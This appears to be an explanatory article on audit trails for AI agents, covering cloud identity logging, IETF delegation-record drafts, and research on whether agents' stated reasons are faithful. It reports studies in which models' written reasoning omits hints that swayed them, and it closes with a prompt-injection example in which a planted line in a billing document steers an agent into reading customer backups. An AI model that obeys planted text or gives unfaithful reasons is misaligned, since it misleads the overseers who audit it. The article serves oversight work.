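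The optional source identity field records the original user. An administrator has to allow it in the role's trust policy, which determines who can take on the role. Once a program has set the value, it can't change it during the session, and the value carries over if the session takes on another role. A session name doesn't carry over, so source identity is better suited to a chain of roles. The field is still accurate only if the program supplied the right person.

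Session tags are name-value pairs, such as `project: storage-costs`, that a program attaches when it takes on a role. A company can also put permanent tags on the role itself, and AWS recommends `PrincipalType: Agent`. Tags could hold a task number, but AWS warns that they appear in CloudTrail mainly for management calls, which create or configure resources, made with session tags. Some service-specific entries omit them. Reading a stored file is a data event rather than a management call, so an investigator shouldn't rely on finding the tag in the entry for the backup. AWS recommends searching by role name first and using the tag as a secondary filter.

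### The AgentCore workload token

Many users have no AWS identity at all. A customer who signs in to a company's app, for example, may use an agent that runs on AWS without ever having an AWS account. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the provider's platform for running agents, has a token for this situation:

1. The user signs in through the app's own identity provider and receives an access token.
2. The agent sends that token to AgentCore in a call named `GetWorkloadAccessTokenForJWT`.
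3. AgentCore verifies the token and returns a new one, which identifies the agent and has the user's details embedded as claims.
4. Services that receive the new token can make decisions based on both identities.

The agent never takes on the user's credentials, or an AWS role on the user's behalf, which helps keep the user and the agent separate. AgentCore runs the agent under an execution role, which the agent uses to call other AWS services. If the agent reads a backup that way, CloudTrail would attribute the read to the execution role. The user's name would remain in the workload token, outside the fields that CloudTrail uses for the caller, so the company would still need a way to link the read to the user.

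Each AgentCore tool gateway also has its own execution role, which several agents may share by calling tools through the gateway. The gateway passes on the user's context so that the next service can check it, but it doesn't take on an AWS identity for the user.

Companies that use Amazon Cognito, a sign-in service, can build something similar. Their own code verifies the user's token and adds an `onBehalfOf` claim to the agent's token, which AWS describes as a custom extension. This puts the agent in `sub` and the user in `onBehalfOf`, whereas a token that follows RFC 8693 has the user in `sub` and the agent in `act`. In a Cognito system built this way, a search for the analyst's `sub` would therefore miss the agent's work.

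The log will be incomplete unless the company also turns on data events for the bucket. AWS recommends turning on data events for AgentCore's memory, gateway and runtime as well. Without those, the log could show that the agent read a file but lack the AgentCore operations around it.

When agents send each other tasks through AgentCore's runtime, each agent has an independent role session. No chain of roles connects these sessions, so session names and source identity can't be used to work out which agent called which. AWS's solution is to pass a correlation identifier with the messages.

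### Google Cloud: delegation information and justifications

Google Cloud gives programs their own identities, called service accounts. As of 2025, a person or program with the right permission could obtain short-lived credentials for a service account and act as it. Google calls this impersonation, but it is closer to delegation as RFC 8693 defines the terms, because the audit logs usually keep both identities. In a log entry, `principalEmail` contains the service account, and `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` lists the identities that obtained the credentials, in order.

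Whether the analyst appears in that list depends on how the agent got its credentials. If she runs the agent on her laptop and it uses her sign-in to get the service account's credentials, the list can include her. If the agent runs on a company server with the service account attached, it can make the call directly. That call doesn't use the analyst's sign-in to the agent's chat window, so there is no reason for that sign-in to appear in Google's log.

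Google's Privileged Access Manager grants temporary privileges. An administrator defines which role people can request, for how long, and who must approve the request. The administrator can also require a written justification. The service records each request and any resulting grant.

The justification gives an investigator a reason for the grant, but not for each call made under it. If an agent were given an hour's access to "investigate October storage costs" and read a hundred files, the justification wouldn't show which reads the task needed. If the agent wrote the justification, it would record only the reason the agent gave. Companies can also attach custom information to storage logs, which relates more closely to individual calls.

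### Microsoft: sign-in logs and on-behalf-of tokens

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, issues the tokens for the Azure cloud and many other Microsoft products. Entra's sign-in logs have separate categories for people, applications and managed identities, which are credentials that Azure manages for a program. An investigator who checked only the analyst's sign-ins could miss an agent that signed in as an application.

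Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID in May 2025, which gives agents identities separate from those of ordinary applications. It was still in preview at the end of that year. Without it, an agent can sign in as an application, and only the application's name or the company's own list shows that a language model is choosing the actions.

An agent working for a signed-in user can use Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow, in which a program that has received the user's token exchanges it for one that works with the next service. The new token identifies both the user and the application that requested it. Microsoft designed the flow before RFC 8693 existed, and the ordinary version doesn't use nested `act` claims. So if the cost agent passes the job to a storage agent, the storage agent's token identifies only the analyst and the storage agent. The cost agent's involvement has to be found in the records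 of the earlier exchange.

Sign-in logs record tokens being issued, not what their holders did with them. Azure's activity log covers changes to resources, such as creating or deleting a storage account. Azure records reads of the files inside in separate resource logs, which the customer has to set up.

Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management also lets people activate a powerful role for a limited time, and an administrator can require them to enter a justification or a ticket number. As with Google's version, this text explains why the person needed the temporary role, but not why they made each access with it.

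### The three providers compared

The Google Cloud and Microsoft columns describe the services as of 2025, when Microsoft in particular was still adding features for agents.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the user visible? | If the agent uses the user's sign-in, or the company puts the user in the source identity or session name | If the call uses the user's credentials, or the user obtained the service account's credentials | If the agent uses a user token, including an on-behalf-of token |
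| Is the agent visible? | If it has its own role, or the call goes through the AWS MCP Server | If it has its own service account | If it has its own application or agent identity |
| Is there a field for a reason? | None in a CloudTrail record | A justification for temporary privileges, and optional custom information in storage logs | A justification for activating a privileged role |
| What is unlogged by default? | Data events, including reads of stored files | Most data access, except in BigQuery | Access to data inside Azure resources, such as reads of stored files |

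The answers in the first two rows all begin with "if" because every provider can show both identities but also lets a company build an agent that hides one of them. The problem in the last row is probably the most urgent to fix, because a company can add a missing user to its session names later but can't recover an entry for a file read that the provider never logged.

### Shared service accounts

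When several people or agents share a service account, the account name in a log doesn't identify which of them was behind a request. Suppose three analysts use two agents, and both agents read storage through an account called `reporting-service`. The log will list `reporting-service` as the caller for every file read. An investigator might guess which analyst an agent acted for if only one was working at the time, but timing won't distinguish between two analysts who asked questions in the same minute.

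AWS advises against using a single account for multiple agents because it makes it harder to attribute actions and respond to incidents. If each agent has its own account, the log can identify the agent but not the person using it. For example, it can show whether the cost agent or the payroll agent acted, but not which of three analysts was using the cost agent.

The record of which user and agents are behind a request is often lost at the last step, even when a company has handled every earlier step properly. In Ping Identity's example, a user's request passes through two agents to an MCP server, and the token at each stage fully records the earlier stages. The MCP server must then call the system that holds the data. Ping says this connection typically uses an API key, an access token or a dedicated service account. With a key or a service account, that system may never receive the nested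 token.

South describes the same weak point. OAuth is MCP's standard for the connection between an agent and an MCP server, but when the whitepaper appeared in October 2025, MCP had no complete standard for how that server should identify itself to the next system, such as Salesforce or GitHub. Developers often wrote their own solutions.

AgentCore can avoid the problem for outside services that support OAuth. It stores their tokens separately for each agent and user, and an agent can't retrieve a token obtained for someone else. A call to Salesforce can then use access that the analyst granted instead of a company-wide account. If a service accepts only one company-wide key, every call would still appear to come from the same caller. The MCP server's log is then the last place where both the analyst and the agent appear, so the company needs to keep it.

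Some agents work for several people at once. An agent in a team's chat channel might receive a question from the analyst, a correction from her manager and a further request from an engineer, all with different permissions. The `sub` claim can identify only one of them. According to South, no popular protocol supports agents shared in this way.

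## How to link a request, its grant and the resource accessed

A company that keeps all the logs described so far will have the analyst's question in one system, the grant in another and the read of the backup in a third. To join them, it needs an identifier that each system copies into its own records. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a common design for such records. It is an individual submission to the IETF that no working group has adopted.

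### Four kinds of record

| Record | What it captures | Who writes it | In the storage example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | The user's side, such as the chat application | The analyst's question |
| Delegation | One party passing authority to another, with its scope and limits | The agent passing it on | The cost agent giving the storage agent permission to read a backup |
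| Action | A call to a tool or service | The agent, or the service that received the call | The read of the backup |
| Authorization transition | A change in what someone may do | No fixed writer, though the authorization server is the obvious choice | The analyst's approval to read backups |

The draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz is inconsistent about who writes an action record. In the overview, agents write action records and services write separate "service records". But the list of four record types omits service records, and they define an action record as one made at the boundary where the call took effect. An investigator would want the service's version because it shows the request that arrived, even if the agent reported sending something different.

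The current version dates from September 2026. The first, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, appeared in May with the same four types and the same sample records. The new version drops "AI" from the title, widens the design to cover other complex software, and adds a description of agents that call further agents. It also states that the records are for working out afterwards what happened, and that using them to block an agent while it works is out of scope.

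They also added an option for each agent to run its own record store and exchange records with the agents it deals with. This avoids building a separate channel but, they acknowledge, requires more trust in whoever runs the agent. Finally, they regrouped the eleven specifications the design might need under six headings.

### Trace and parent identifiers

Each record has its own `event_id` and two fields that connect it to other records. The `trace_id`, a correlation identifier, is the same in every record of one task, so searching for it returns all of that task's records. The `parent_id` contains the `event_id` of an earlier record that led to this one.

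These values have to be sent with each web request. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest putting them in the request's headers or in an `audit` claim inside the access token. Existing tracing conventions, such as W3C Trace Context, already pass identifiers between programs but would need extensions to cover identity, delegation and the current permissions. All the field names are placeholders for now. The sample token has the agent in `sub`, although the draft's text reserves that claim for the user.

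No central system matches the records, so the trail depends on every participant copying the identifiers correctly. In one example involving three organizations, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight, the agent contacts a booking agency's agent, and that agent contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't find out which of the three agents was at fault, and so has a weak case for a refund.

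An identifier passed to another company also discloses information. The airline could learn roughly how large the task was, which parties took part earlier and how the steps were arranged. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, encrypting the identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it, or replacing the list of earlier parties with a meaningless code before the request leaves the company. If the originating company uses such a code, it must keep the table that translates it back, or it too will be unable to link the request to those parties.

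### The storage question in five records

Suppose the analyst's question reaches the cost agent, which may read billing data and list backup files. After three minutes the agent asks to read the backups as well, and she approves. It then has the storage agent read one of them. The records below follow the draft's format in a shortened form:

```json
{"event_id": "int-1", "trace_id": "t-71", "parent_id": null,
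 "timestamp": "09:00:00", "type": "interaction",
 "actor": "analyst",
 "text": "Why did storage spending rise in October?"}

{"event_id": "auth-1", "trace_id": "t-71", "parent_id": "int-1",
 "timestamp": "09:00:04", "type": "authorization_transition",
 "holder": "cost-agent", "trigger": "initial_grant",
 "previous_scope": [],
 "new_scope": ["billing.read", "backups.list"]}

{"event_id": "auth-2", "trace_id": "t-71", "parent_id": "auth-1",
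 "timestamp": "09:03:10", "type": "authorization_transition",
 "holder": "cost-agent", "trigger": "user_approval",
 "actor": "analyst",
 "previous_scope": ["billing.read", "backups.list"],
 "new_scope": ["billing.read", "backups.list", "backups.read"]}

{"event_id": "del-1", "trace_id": "t-71", "parent_id": "auth-2",
 "timestamp": "09:03:15", "type": "delegation",
 "delegator": "cost-agent", "delegatee": "storage-agent",
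 "scope": ["backups.read"], "expires_at": "09:20:00"}

{"event_id": "act-1", "trace_id": "t-71", "parent_id": "del-1",
 "timestamp": "09:03:20", "type": "action",
 "actor": "storage-agent", "on_behalf_of": "analyst",
 "operation": "GetObject",
 "resource": "customer-db-backups/october-31.dump"}
```

The chat application would write the first record, the authorization server the next two, the cost agent the fourth, and the storage service the last.

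The `holder` and `resource` fields are additions to the draft's samples. The sample transition record names the person who approved a change but not the agent whose permissions changed, so `holder` identifies the agent. The sample action record gives only a service and an operation, `calendar.service` and `create_event`. An equivalent record here would show that the agent read something from storage but not which file, so `resource` identifies the file.

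An investigator who wants to know why someone read the backup bucket can start with a database query:

```sql
SELECT q.actor, q.text
FROM records AS a
JOIN records AS q ON q.trace_id = a.trace_id
WHERE a.resource LIKE 'customer-db-backups/%'
  AND q.type = 'interaction';
```

The query finds every action on the bucket, takes each action's trace identifier, and returns the interaction with the same identifier. In this example, it returns the analyst and her question about October.

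Following the parent references back from `act-1` gives the rest of the explanation. The storage agent read the file under a delegation from the cost agent. The cost agent was working on the analyst's question at the time, and could delegate that permission because she had approved it five seconds earlier.

The investigator now knows which request the read belonged to and how it was permitted. The five records don't show why the agent read the contents of a backup when it could already list the file sizes.

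The single `parent_id` also limits the format to one direct cause per action. Several later actions can share a parent, so the format can show an agent reading an inbox once and then using the emails for both a summary and a theft. But if an action has two causes, such as the analyst's question and an instruction planted in a billing document, the agent's software has to choose one as the parent. If it always chose the user's request, the trail wouldn't link the action to the planted instruction.

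### If the read loses its identifier

The last record is the hardest to obtain in this form because AWS CloudTrail has no field for a trace or a parent. A company could put both in the session name. The storage agent's program would request new credentials for each delegation, under a name such as `t-71.del-1`, and the company's log collector would split the name into two fields.

Suppose the program uses the same session name, `storage-agent`, every time. The first four records are intact, and CloudTrail still shows the storage agent's role reading the file at 09:03:20, but the query above returns nothing. If an engineer had asked the same agent at 09:02 to test whether the backups could be restored, either request could explain the read. The investigator could show that the analyst had approved access to the backups and that the storage agent opened one, but not that the approval led to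 that read.

Losing only one of the two identifiers does less damage:

| Missing from the last record | What the investigator can still do | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| `parent_id` | Match the read to the analyst's question | The direct link to the delegation and approval behind it |
| `trace_id` | Follow the parent references back to the question, if every record on the way survives | The ability to find the read by searching for the task |
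| Both | See the role, the file and the time | Any recorded link to the question |

A wrong identifier can be worse than a missing one, because the query then returns a false answer that looks reliable. The credentials in AWS's example last an hour. If a program reused them for the analyst's next question, it would label the new reads with the old task.

### Why permissions need a history

The cost agent had no permission to read backups at 09:02 but had it by 09:04. A log that stored only the agent's current permissions would be wrong about one of those times. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore treat authorization as a state that changes over time, and want a record of each initial grant, approval, narrowing, revocation and expiry.

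To find what an agent was allowed to do at time *t*, an investigator takes the `new_scope` from its latest transition at or before *t* and removes anything that had expired. For the storage agent, the delegation record also counts, since that is how it got its permission. Suppose a security engineer revokes this permission at 09:10. Four reads of the same file would then have different explanations, even if the storage service allowed them all and logged each one as `GetObject`:

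| Time of read | The storage agent's position | Authorized? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:00 | The cost agent has not delegated anything to it | No |
| 09:03:20 | It holds `backups.read` | Yes |
| 09:12:00 | The engineer has revoked the permission | No, although its token may still work |
| 09:25:00 | The delegation has also passed its expiry time | No |

The 09:12 read would look legitimate if the company kept only the approvals, and the 09:03 read would look like a violation if it kept only the permissions in force at the end of the day.

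The storage agent received only one of the cost agent's three permissions. This narrowing matters because an investigator who could see only the cost agent's grant might wrongly conclude that the storage agent was also allowed to read billing data.

Expiry is the easiest change to leave out because it happens automatically. A company can record the expiry time when it makes the grant, as `del-1` does, or have the authorization server write a record when the grant expires.

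In one of the draft's sample records, an agent uses the permission `calendar.write` to create a calendar event at 10:00. In another record with the same trace identifier, a user's approval at 10:02 adds `calendar.write` to a scope that previously allowed only reading. The samples probably weren't meant to be read together, but an auditor who found these records in a real log would have to ask why the agent used the permission two minutes before the approval.

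The auditor would also have to rule out a clock error, because different systems wrote the records. Parent references help with this, because `del-1` has `auth-2` as its parent, which implies that the approval came first even if the cost agent's clock is a minute slow.

### The minimum fields in the AIMS draft

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a complete trail. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, known as AIMS after the "Agent Identity Management System" it describes, has a shorter list that every audit log would have to cover:

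- the authenticated agent
- the user or system that delegated the task, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the decision
- the time and a correlation identifier
- the posture assessment or risk state that influenced the decision
- any revocation or other remedial step, and its cause

A posture assessment checks the condition of the agent and its surroundings, such as whether the agent is running the approved software version. Recording the result lets investigators explain decisions that would otherwise look inconsistent. For example, the authorization server might let the cost agent list backups at 09:00 but refuse the same request at 10:00 because of a security alert at 09:40. An investigator who saw only the two decisions could mistake the refusal for a fault.

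The list requires a cause when someone revokes access, but not a reason for the access itself. An investigator could use the correlation identifier to find the request in another system, if that system kept it.

The list also omits the exact arguments of the action. This may do little harm for a file read, since the resource field can identify the file. But if the agent queried the customer database, the minimum record could contain only the database's name and the word "query". An auditor would need the text of the query to tell whether the agent counted the customers or copied all their addresses.

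The list comes from the July 2026 version of Kasselman and colleagues' draft. By September, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the draft and replaced it with a version under the group's own name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the draft, so the list could still change before the draft becomes a standard.

### Carrying proof of the user's approval

The record `auth-2` shows that the analyst approved access to the backups, but not what she saw on her screen. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, would put that information in the token itself:

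1. The agent requests authorization and includes an entry of type `authorization_evidence` in its `authorization_details`.
2. The authorization server shows the analyst a description of the operation.
3. She clicks "Allow", and the server notes the description, the click and the time.
4. The server signs these details, adds them to the entry and issues the token.

The service that receives the token can check the signature, and the authors recommend that it log the evidence identifier alongside the operation and its outcome. The completed entry could contain:

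| Field | Possible value for the storage example | Covered by the evidence signature? |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | A unique identifier for this approval | Yes |
| `displayed_content` | "Read the 31 October customer database backup" | Yes |
| `user_action` | `button_click` | Yes |
| `timestamp` | When she clicked | Yes |
| `semantic_expansion_level` | `high` | No |
| `proposal_ref` | A reference to what the agent first asked for | No |
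| `evidence_ref` | A link to an earlier approval, if there was one | No |

The last three belong to the entry's `audit_trail` section, which describes how the system got from the user's request to the operation. The expansion level has four possible values, including `none` if the user specified everything, as in "transfer $100 to account X", and `high` if the agent derived a multi-step plan from a general goal. A question about storage spending that leads an agent to open a backup would presumably count as `high`.

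An investigator could tell from that label that the agent had done a lot of interpreting, but not what the interpretation was. In the March 2026 version, Liu and colleagues had separate `evidence` and `audit_trail` claims, and `audit_trail` included an optional field for notes. Their sample note recorded that the system had taken "cheap" to mean a $50 limit. They dropped the field in June when they moved everything into `authorization_details`. It would have been the most useful field for the storage example, because it could have recorded how the agent turned a question about costs into a reason to read customer data.

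The evidence isn't required to include the analyst's question either. The `displayed_content` field holds the description that the authorization server showed her and she approved, which may be quite different from her own words. The agent's original proposal could help connect the two, but the draft has no method for retrieving it from the reference, so an investigator would need access to the authorization server's own records.

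The missing signature on `audit_trail` matters less when the whole token is a signed JWT, because the token's signature covers everything inside it. Some companies instead use opaque tokens, which are random strings that a service looks up with the authorization server. The evidence signature is then the only one, and it doesn't cover the expansion level or the reference to the proposal.

A valid signature shows that the authorization server recorded an approval, but it doesn't guarantee that the user made a deliberate choice. One of the recommended values for `user_action` is `implicit_consent`, whose meaning is unclear because confirmation is defined as an explicit action. An agent that runs on a schedule under its own authority can't produce evidence of user confirmation at all, because there is no user to ask.

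The status page lists the June version of Liu and colleagues' draft as an individual draft with no working group. This version expires in December 2026.

### Hashing what each agent produced

*Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), another individual draft, uses "intent" in a different sense from the five described earlier. It proposes recording the content that passes between agents. Each agent, and each filter that checks or alters an agent's output, would add a signed entry with a hash of what it received and a hash of what it produced.

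Signed log entries are meant to settle disputes about where an instruction came from. Suppose the storage agent receives an instruction to copy every backup, and the team running the cost agent denies that their agent sent it. If the cost agent signed an entry whose output hash matches the instruction, the denial fails. If a filter changed the instruction on the way, the filter's entry will have different input and output hashes.

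A task can easily produce 20 to 50 entries, too many to fit comfortably in a token. The entries therefore go into a separate registry, and the token carries a Merkle root, one hash that commits to the whole list. With four entries whose hashes are *d*₁ to *d*₄, the root is

root = H( H(*d*₁ ‖ *d*₂) ‖ H(*d*₃ ‖ *d*₄) )

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Changing any entry changes its hash, then the hash of its pair, then the root. To prove that the third entry is in the list, the registry only has to supply *d*₄ and H(*d*₁ ‖ *d*₂), from which anyone can recalculate the root. For 50 entries, a proof needs at most six hashes.

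An investigator would use the chain as follows:

1. Retrieve the archived token and all the registry's entries for that session.
2. Recalculate the root and compare it with the one in the token.
3. Check the signature on each entry.
4. Check that each entry's output hash equals the next entry's input hash. A mismatch shows where the content changed without a record.
5. For filters that follow fixed rules, run the rules again and compare the results.

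The fourth step suits content that passes from one agent to the next in a single chain. The cost agent would probably combine the analyst's question with billing data before instructing the storage agent, so its input wouldn't match any one earlier output. The comparison could then fail even without tampering.

The draft also gives two conflicting ways to calculate the root. The main text excludes an entry's signature from its hash, while the sample code in the appendix hashes the entire entry. Two companies that followed different parts of the draft would get different roots from the same entries.

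A root covers only the entries that existed when the authorization server issued the token. The token that the storage agent used to open the backup could commit to the instruction the agent had received, but not to what the agent then did with the contents. Those actions would appear under a later root if the agent requested another token.

Services would do few of these checks when a request arrives. For read operations, which the paper classes as low risk, a service would only verify the token's signature and confirm that a root is present. Reading a customer database backup would count as low risk, so the full verification would happen only if someone investigated later.

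The registry stores hashes instead of text, so the chain can show that the agents received a particular question only if the company kept the question elsewhere. The entries describe content rather than permissions. An entry can include a filter's reason for changing a value, but it has no field for why an agent wanted access. A company that adopted the chain would still need the trace identifier and authorization records to connect the analyst's question to the backup. The draft expired on 19 September 2026.

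## Whether an agent's stated reason can be believed

A complete trail can show which question led the cost agent to the backups and who approved the access, but not why the agent wanted to open them. The simplest way to find out is to require the agent to give a reason when it asks to read them. The authorization server would then store that reason with its decision.

An investigator could rely on that reason only if four things were true:

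1. The agent has a reason, meaning that something identifiable led it to make the request.
2. It reports that reason accurately.
3. The report is specific enough to check.
4. Someone checks it.

Researchers have tested whether language models have reasons for what they do and whether they report them, mostly using quiz questions and games. The best evidence on how specific stated reasons are and how to check them comes from hospitals, which asked staff to justify unusual access to patient records long before companies used AI agents.

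### Whether there is a reason to report

A language model could make a request and then write an explanation unrelated to why it made the request. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents' plans and their stated reasons for using tools may be plausible justifications that did not determine what the agents did.

If that were always so, an explanation would be no help in predicting what the model does next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this as follows:

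1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A second model sees the answer but not the explanation, and predicts what the first will say about a slightly different patient.
3. The second model predicts again, this time with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the question about the other patient, which shows whether the predictions were right.

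The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the others were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

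However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

A company could try a similar test on its own agent. Suppose the cost agent says it must open a backup because the file list doesn't show whether the file is compressed. Engineers could rerun the task in a test account where the list does show this. If the agent still opens the backup, the missing information probably wasn't the deciding factor. *Position* (2026) describes this kind of check, in which testers change the factors a model called decisive and see whether its behaviour changes to match. The engineers would need to repeat the test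 because an agent may act differently from run to run.

### Whether the agent reports it accurately

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether this text mentioned hints that the researchers had added to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

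Young ran a similar experiment on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced by the hint. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the tested model's written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

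There were 10,276 such switches for the five kinds of hint that added text to the question. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The kind of hint also mattered:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
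| The question's metadata gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

The models mentioned hints most often when the hints looked improper. This is a problem for an audit trail because much of what influences a cloud agent will look ordinary, such as a remark in a document or an earlier step in the task.

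DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, but these numbers don't show that models have become more honest since 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the provider may have updated the model.

The judging method also made a large difference. Young's alternative method searched for keywords first and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models. It classed 97.3% of cases with the professor hint as acknowledging the hint, compared with 53.9% when Sonnet was the judge. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. An agent's stated reason could likewise mention a document without showing that the document had prompted the request.

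Young also compared how often the models' reasoning and final answers mentioned the hint, using only keywords to detect mentions. About 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A reason sent to an authorization server is closer to a final answer, so a company may want to keep the reasoning as well, if the model's provider makes it available. But the lower figure may be too pessimistic, because Young only asked the models to select an answer and didn't ask them to explain what had influenced them.

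Inserted hints are an artificial test, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering describe their reasoning more accurately than other models, though still not entirely accurately. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes research suggesting that written reasoning is more reliable when a model needs it to do the task. Models can also keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. An agent probably needs its written working to compare hundreds of file sizes, but it doesn't need the sentence it enters in a "reason" box after deciding to open a file, so that sentence deserves less trust.

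### Whether the action follows from the reason

An agent can report its thinking accurately and still not act on it. Wang (2026) studied this in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* with agents playing poker, where software can calculate a reasonable move for each hand. Wang checked separately whether the agents did what they said they would do and whether their decisions followed from the reasons they gave.

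The agents nearly always did what they said they would. When they had to state their decision on a labelled line, their action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When software had to extract the decision from free text, the apparent contradiction rate was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. Most of these apparent contradictions occurred because the software misread the text. For example, an agent might write that it could call but that raising was stronger, and the software would pick out the wrong move.

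The decisions followed less reliably from the reasons. In one hand, Haiku estimated the strength of its cards at 42%, when the bet required only 16.7%. It wrote a rule under which it should have raised, then called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". About a third of Haiku's errors that Wang could classify were of this kind, compared with 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

Similarly, the cost agent could state that it opens files only when their sizes aren't enough, then decide to open one whose size was already enough. Software that compared only the decision with the action would find nothing wrong. A useful record would have separate fields for what the agent intends to do and why its existing access isn't enough, so a reader can check one against the other.

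### What hospital staff wrote

Hospitals can't predict exactly which records their staff will need. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, explains that clinicians must be able to bypass access controls in emergencies and other unexpected situations. Some hospital systems allow this if the clinician gives a reason. An agent might similarly request access beyond its original grant.

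Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, concluded from logs at a group of hospitals in Central Norway that exceptions to access controls were too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptional. Staff used exceptions more than 295,000 times in one month. About 43% of the 12,258 users did so, and they opened the records of about 54% of the 99,352 patients this way. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and so many of the recorded reasons were uninformative or came from a preset list.

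In *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, Alassia, Benítez and colleagues assess the reasons staff gave for opening patient records at a hospital in Buenos Aires. From July 2013, staff could open a record without explanation if they met certain conditions, such as having an appointment with the patient. Otherwise they had to choose a preset reason or type their own. Of 20.5 million accesses in a year, 15% needed a reason. Staff typed about a million of these reasons themselves, and 52% of those were nonsense or acronyms with no clear meaning.

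Fewer people used the box in the second half of the year. The researchers suspected that many had switched to "patient under my care", which took two clicks. They couldn't confirm that the patients were under these people's care, because anyone could choose that option without a check.

The informative reasons did help the hospital improve its rules, for example by showing that nutrition and billing staff had regular needs the original rules didn't cover. Rostad and Edsberg also found such reasons useful for working out how to meet people's needs without exceptions. If the cost agent kept asking to open backups to check their compression, its engineers could add compression details to the file list and stop granting the access.

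People get tired of pop-up windows and may type "asdf" as a reason, but an agent can write a fluent paragraph for every request. That could make auditing harder in one respect, because a compliance officer can spot "asdf" at a glance, while a poor reason from an agent may read as well as a good one.

### Explaining an access from other records

Hospital researchers have also tried to explain accesses without asking anyone. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) looked for a path through the hospital's database from the patient to the employee who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why Dr Dave opened her record. If Nurse Nick works with Dr Dave, the same appointment can explain Nick's access too.

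Fabbri and LeFevre tested this on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses. Simple rules about appointments, visits, documents and repeat access explained 90% of them. The database didn't record who worked together, so they inferred work groups from which employees opened the same patients' records. Adding those groups raised the share explained to over 94% for accesses on the last day of the week.

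Most of that success came from repeat accesses, which the rules explained by the same employee's earlier access, so someone who looked up a neighbour's record on Monday would have an explanation for opening it again on Tuesday. The simple rules explained only 11% of employees' first accesses to a record. Longer paths that included the work groups explained 73%, but they were also more likely to explain accesses that never happened.

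Fabbri and LeFevre measured those false explanations by inventing accesses that paired employees and patients at random, but real snooping is unlikely to be random. A nurse might open the record of a patient on her own ward out of curiosity, and the system would explain that access as part of her job.

The method still reduces reviewers' work. According to Fabbri and LeFevre, hospitals often investigated only after a complaint, or watched the records of famous patients. If the method explained 94% of a week's accesses, roughly 270,000 would remain, still far too many for people to read. In *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2013) added patients' diagnoses to explain more of them. Other hospitals used rules that flagged risky accesses, such as those to a co-worker's record. But in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules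 for Electronic Health Record Systems*, Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) noted that little scientific research had examined how well such rules worked.

A company could explain some of an agent's accesses in the same way. A billing report showing that the backup bucket grew most in October would connect the analyst's question to the bucket without any statement from the agent. But the report would explain listing the files just as well as opening them, so to learn why the agent thought it needed the contents, an investigator would have to look at what the agent said.

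### When an outsider supplies the reason

Suppose an outsider has added a line to one of the billing documents telling readers to confirm the number of customers in each backup before reporting its cost. The agent follows the instruction, asks for access and writes, "I need the customer count to report the cost of this backup." The analyst never asked for a customer count, but the agent has accurately stated why it made the request, so even a model with a perfect score in Young's experiment could give this reason.

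In Young's results, the average hint changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. This gives some idea of how easily inserted text can change what a model does, but the models were answering quiz questions, not requesting access, so the results don't show how often an agent would obey a planted instruction.

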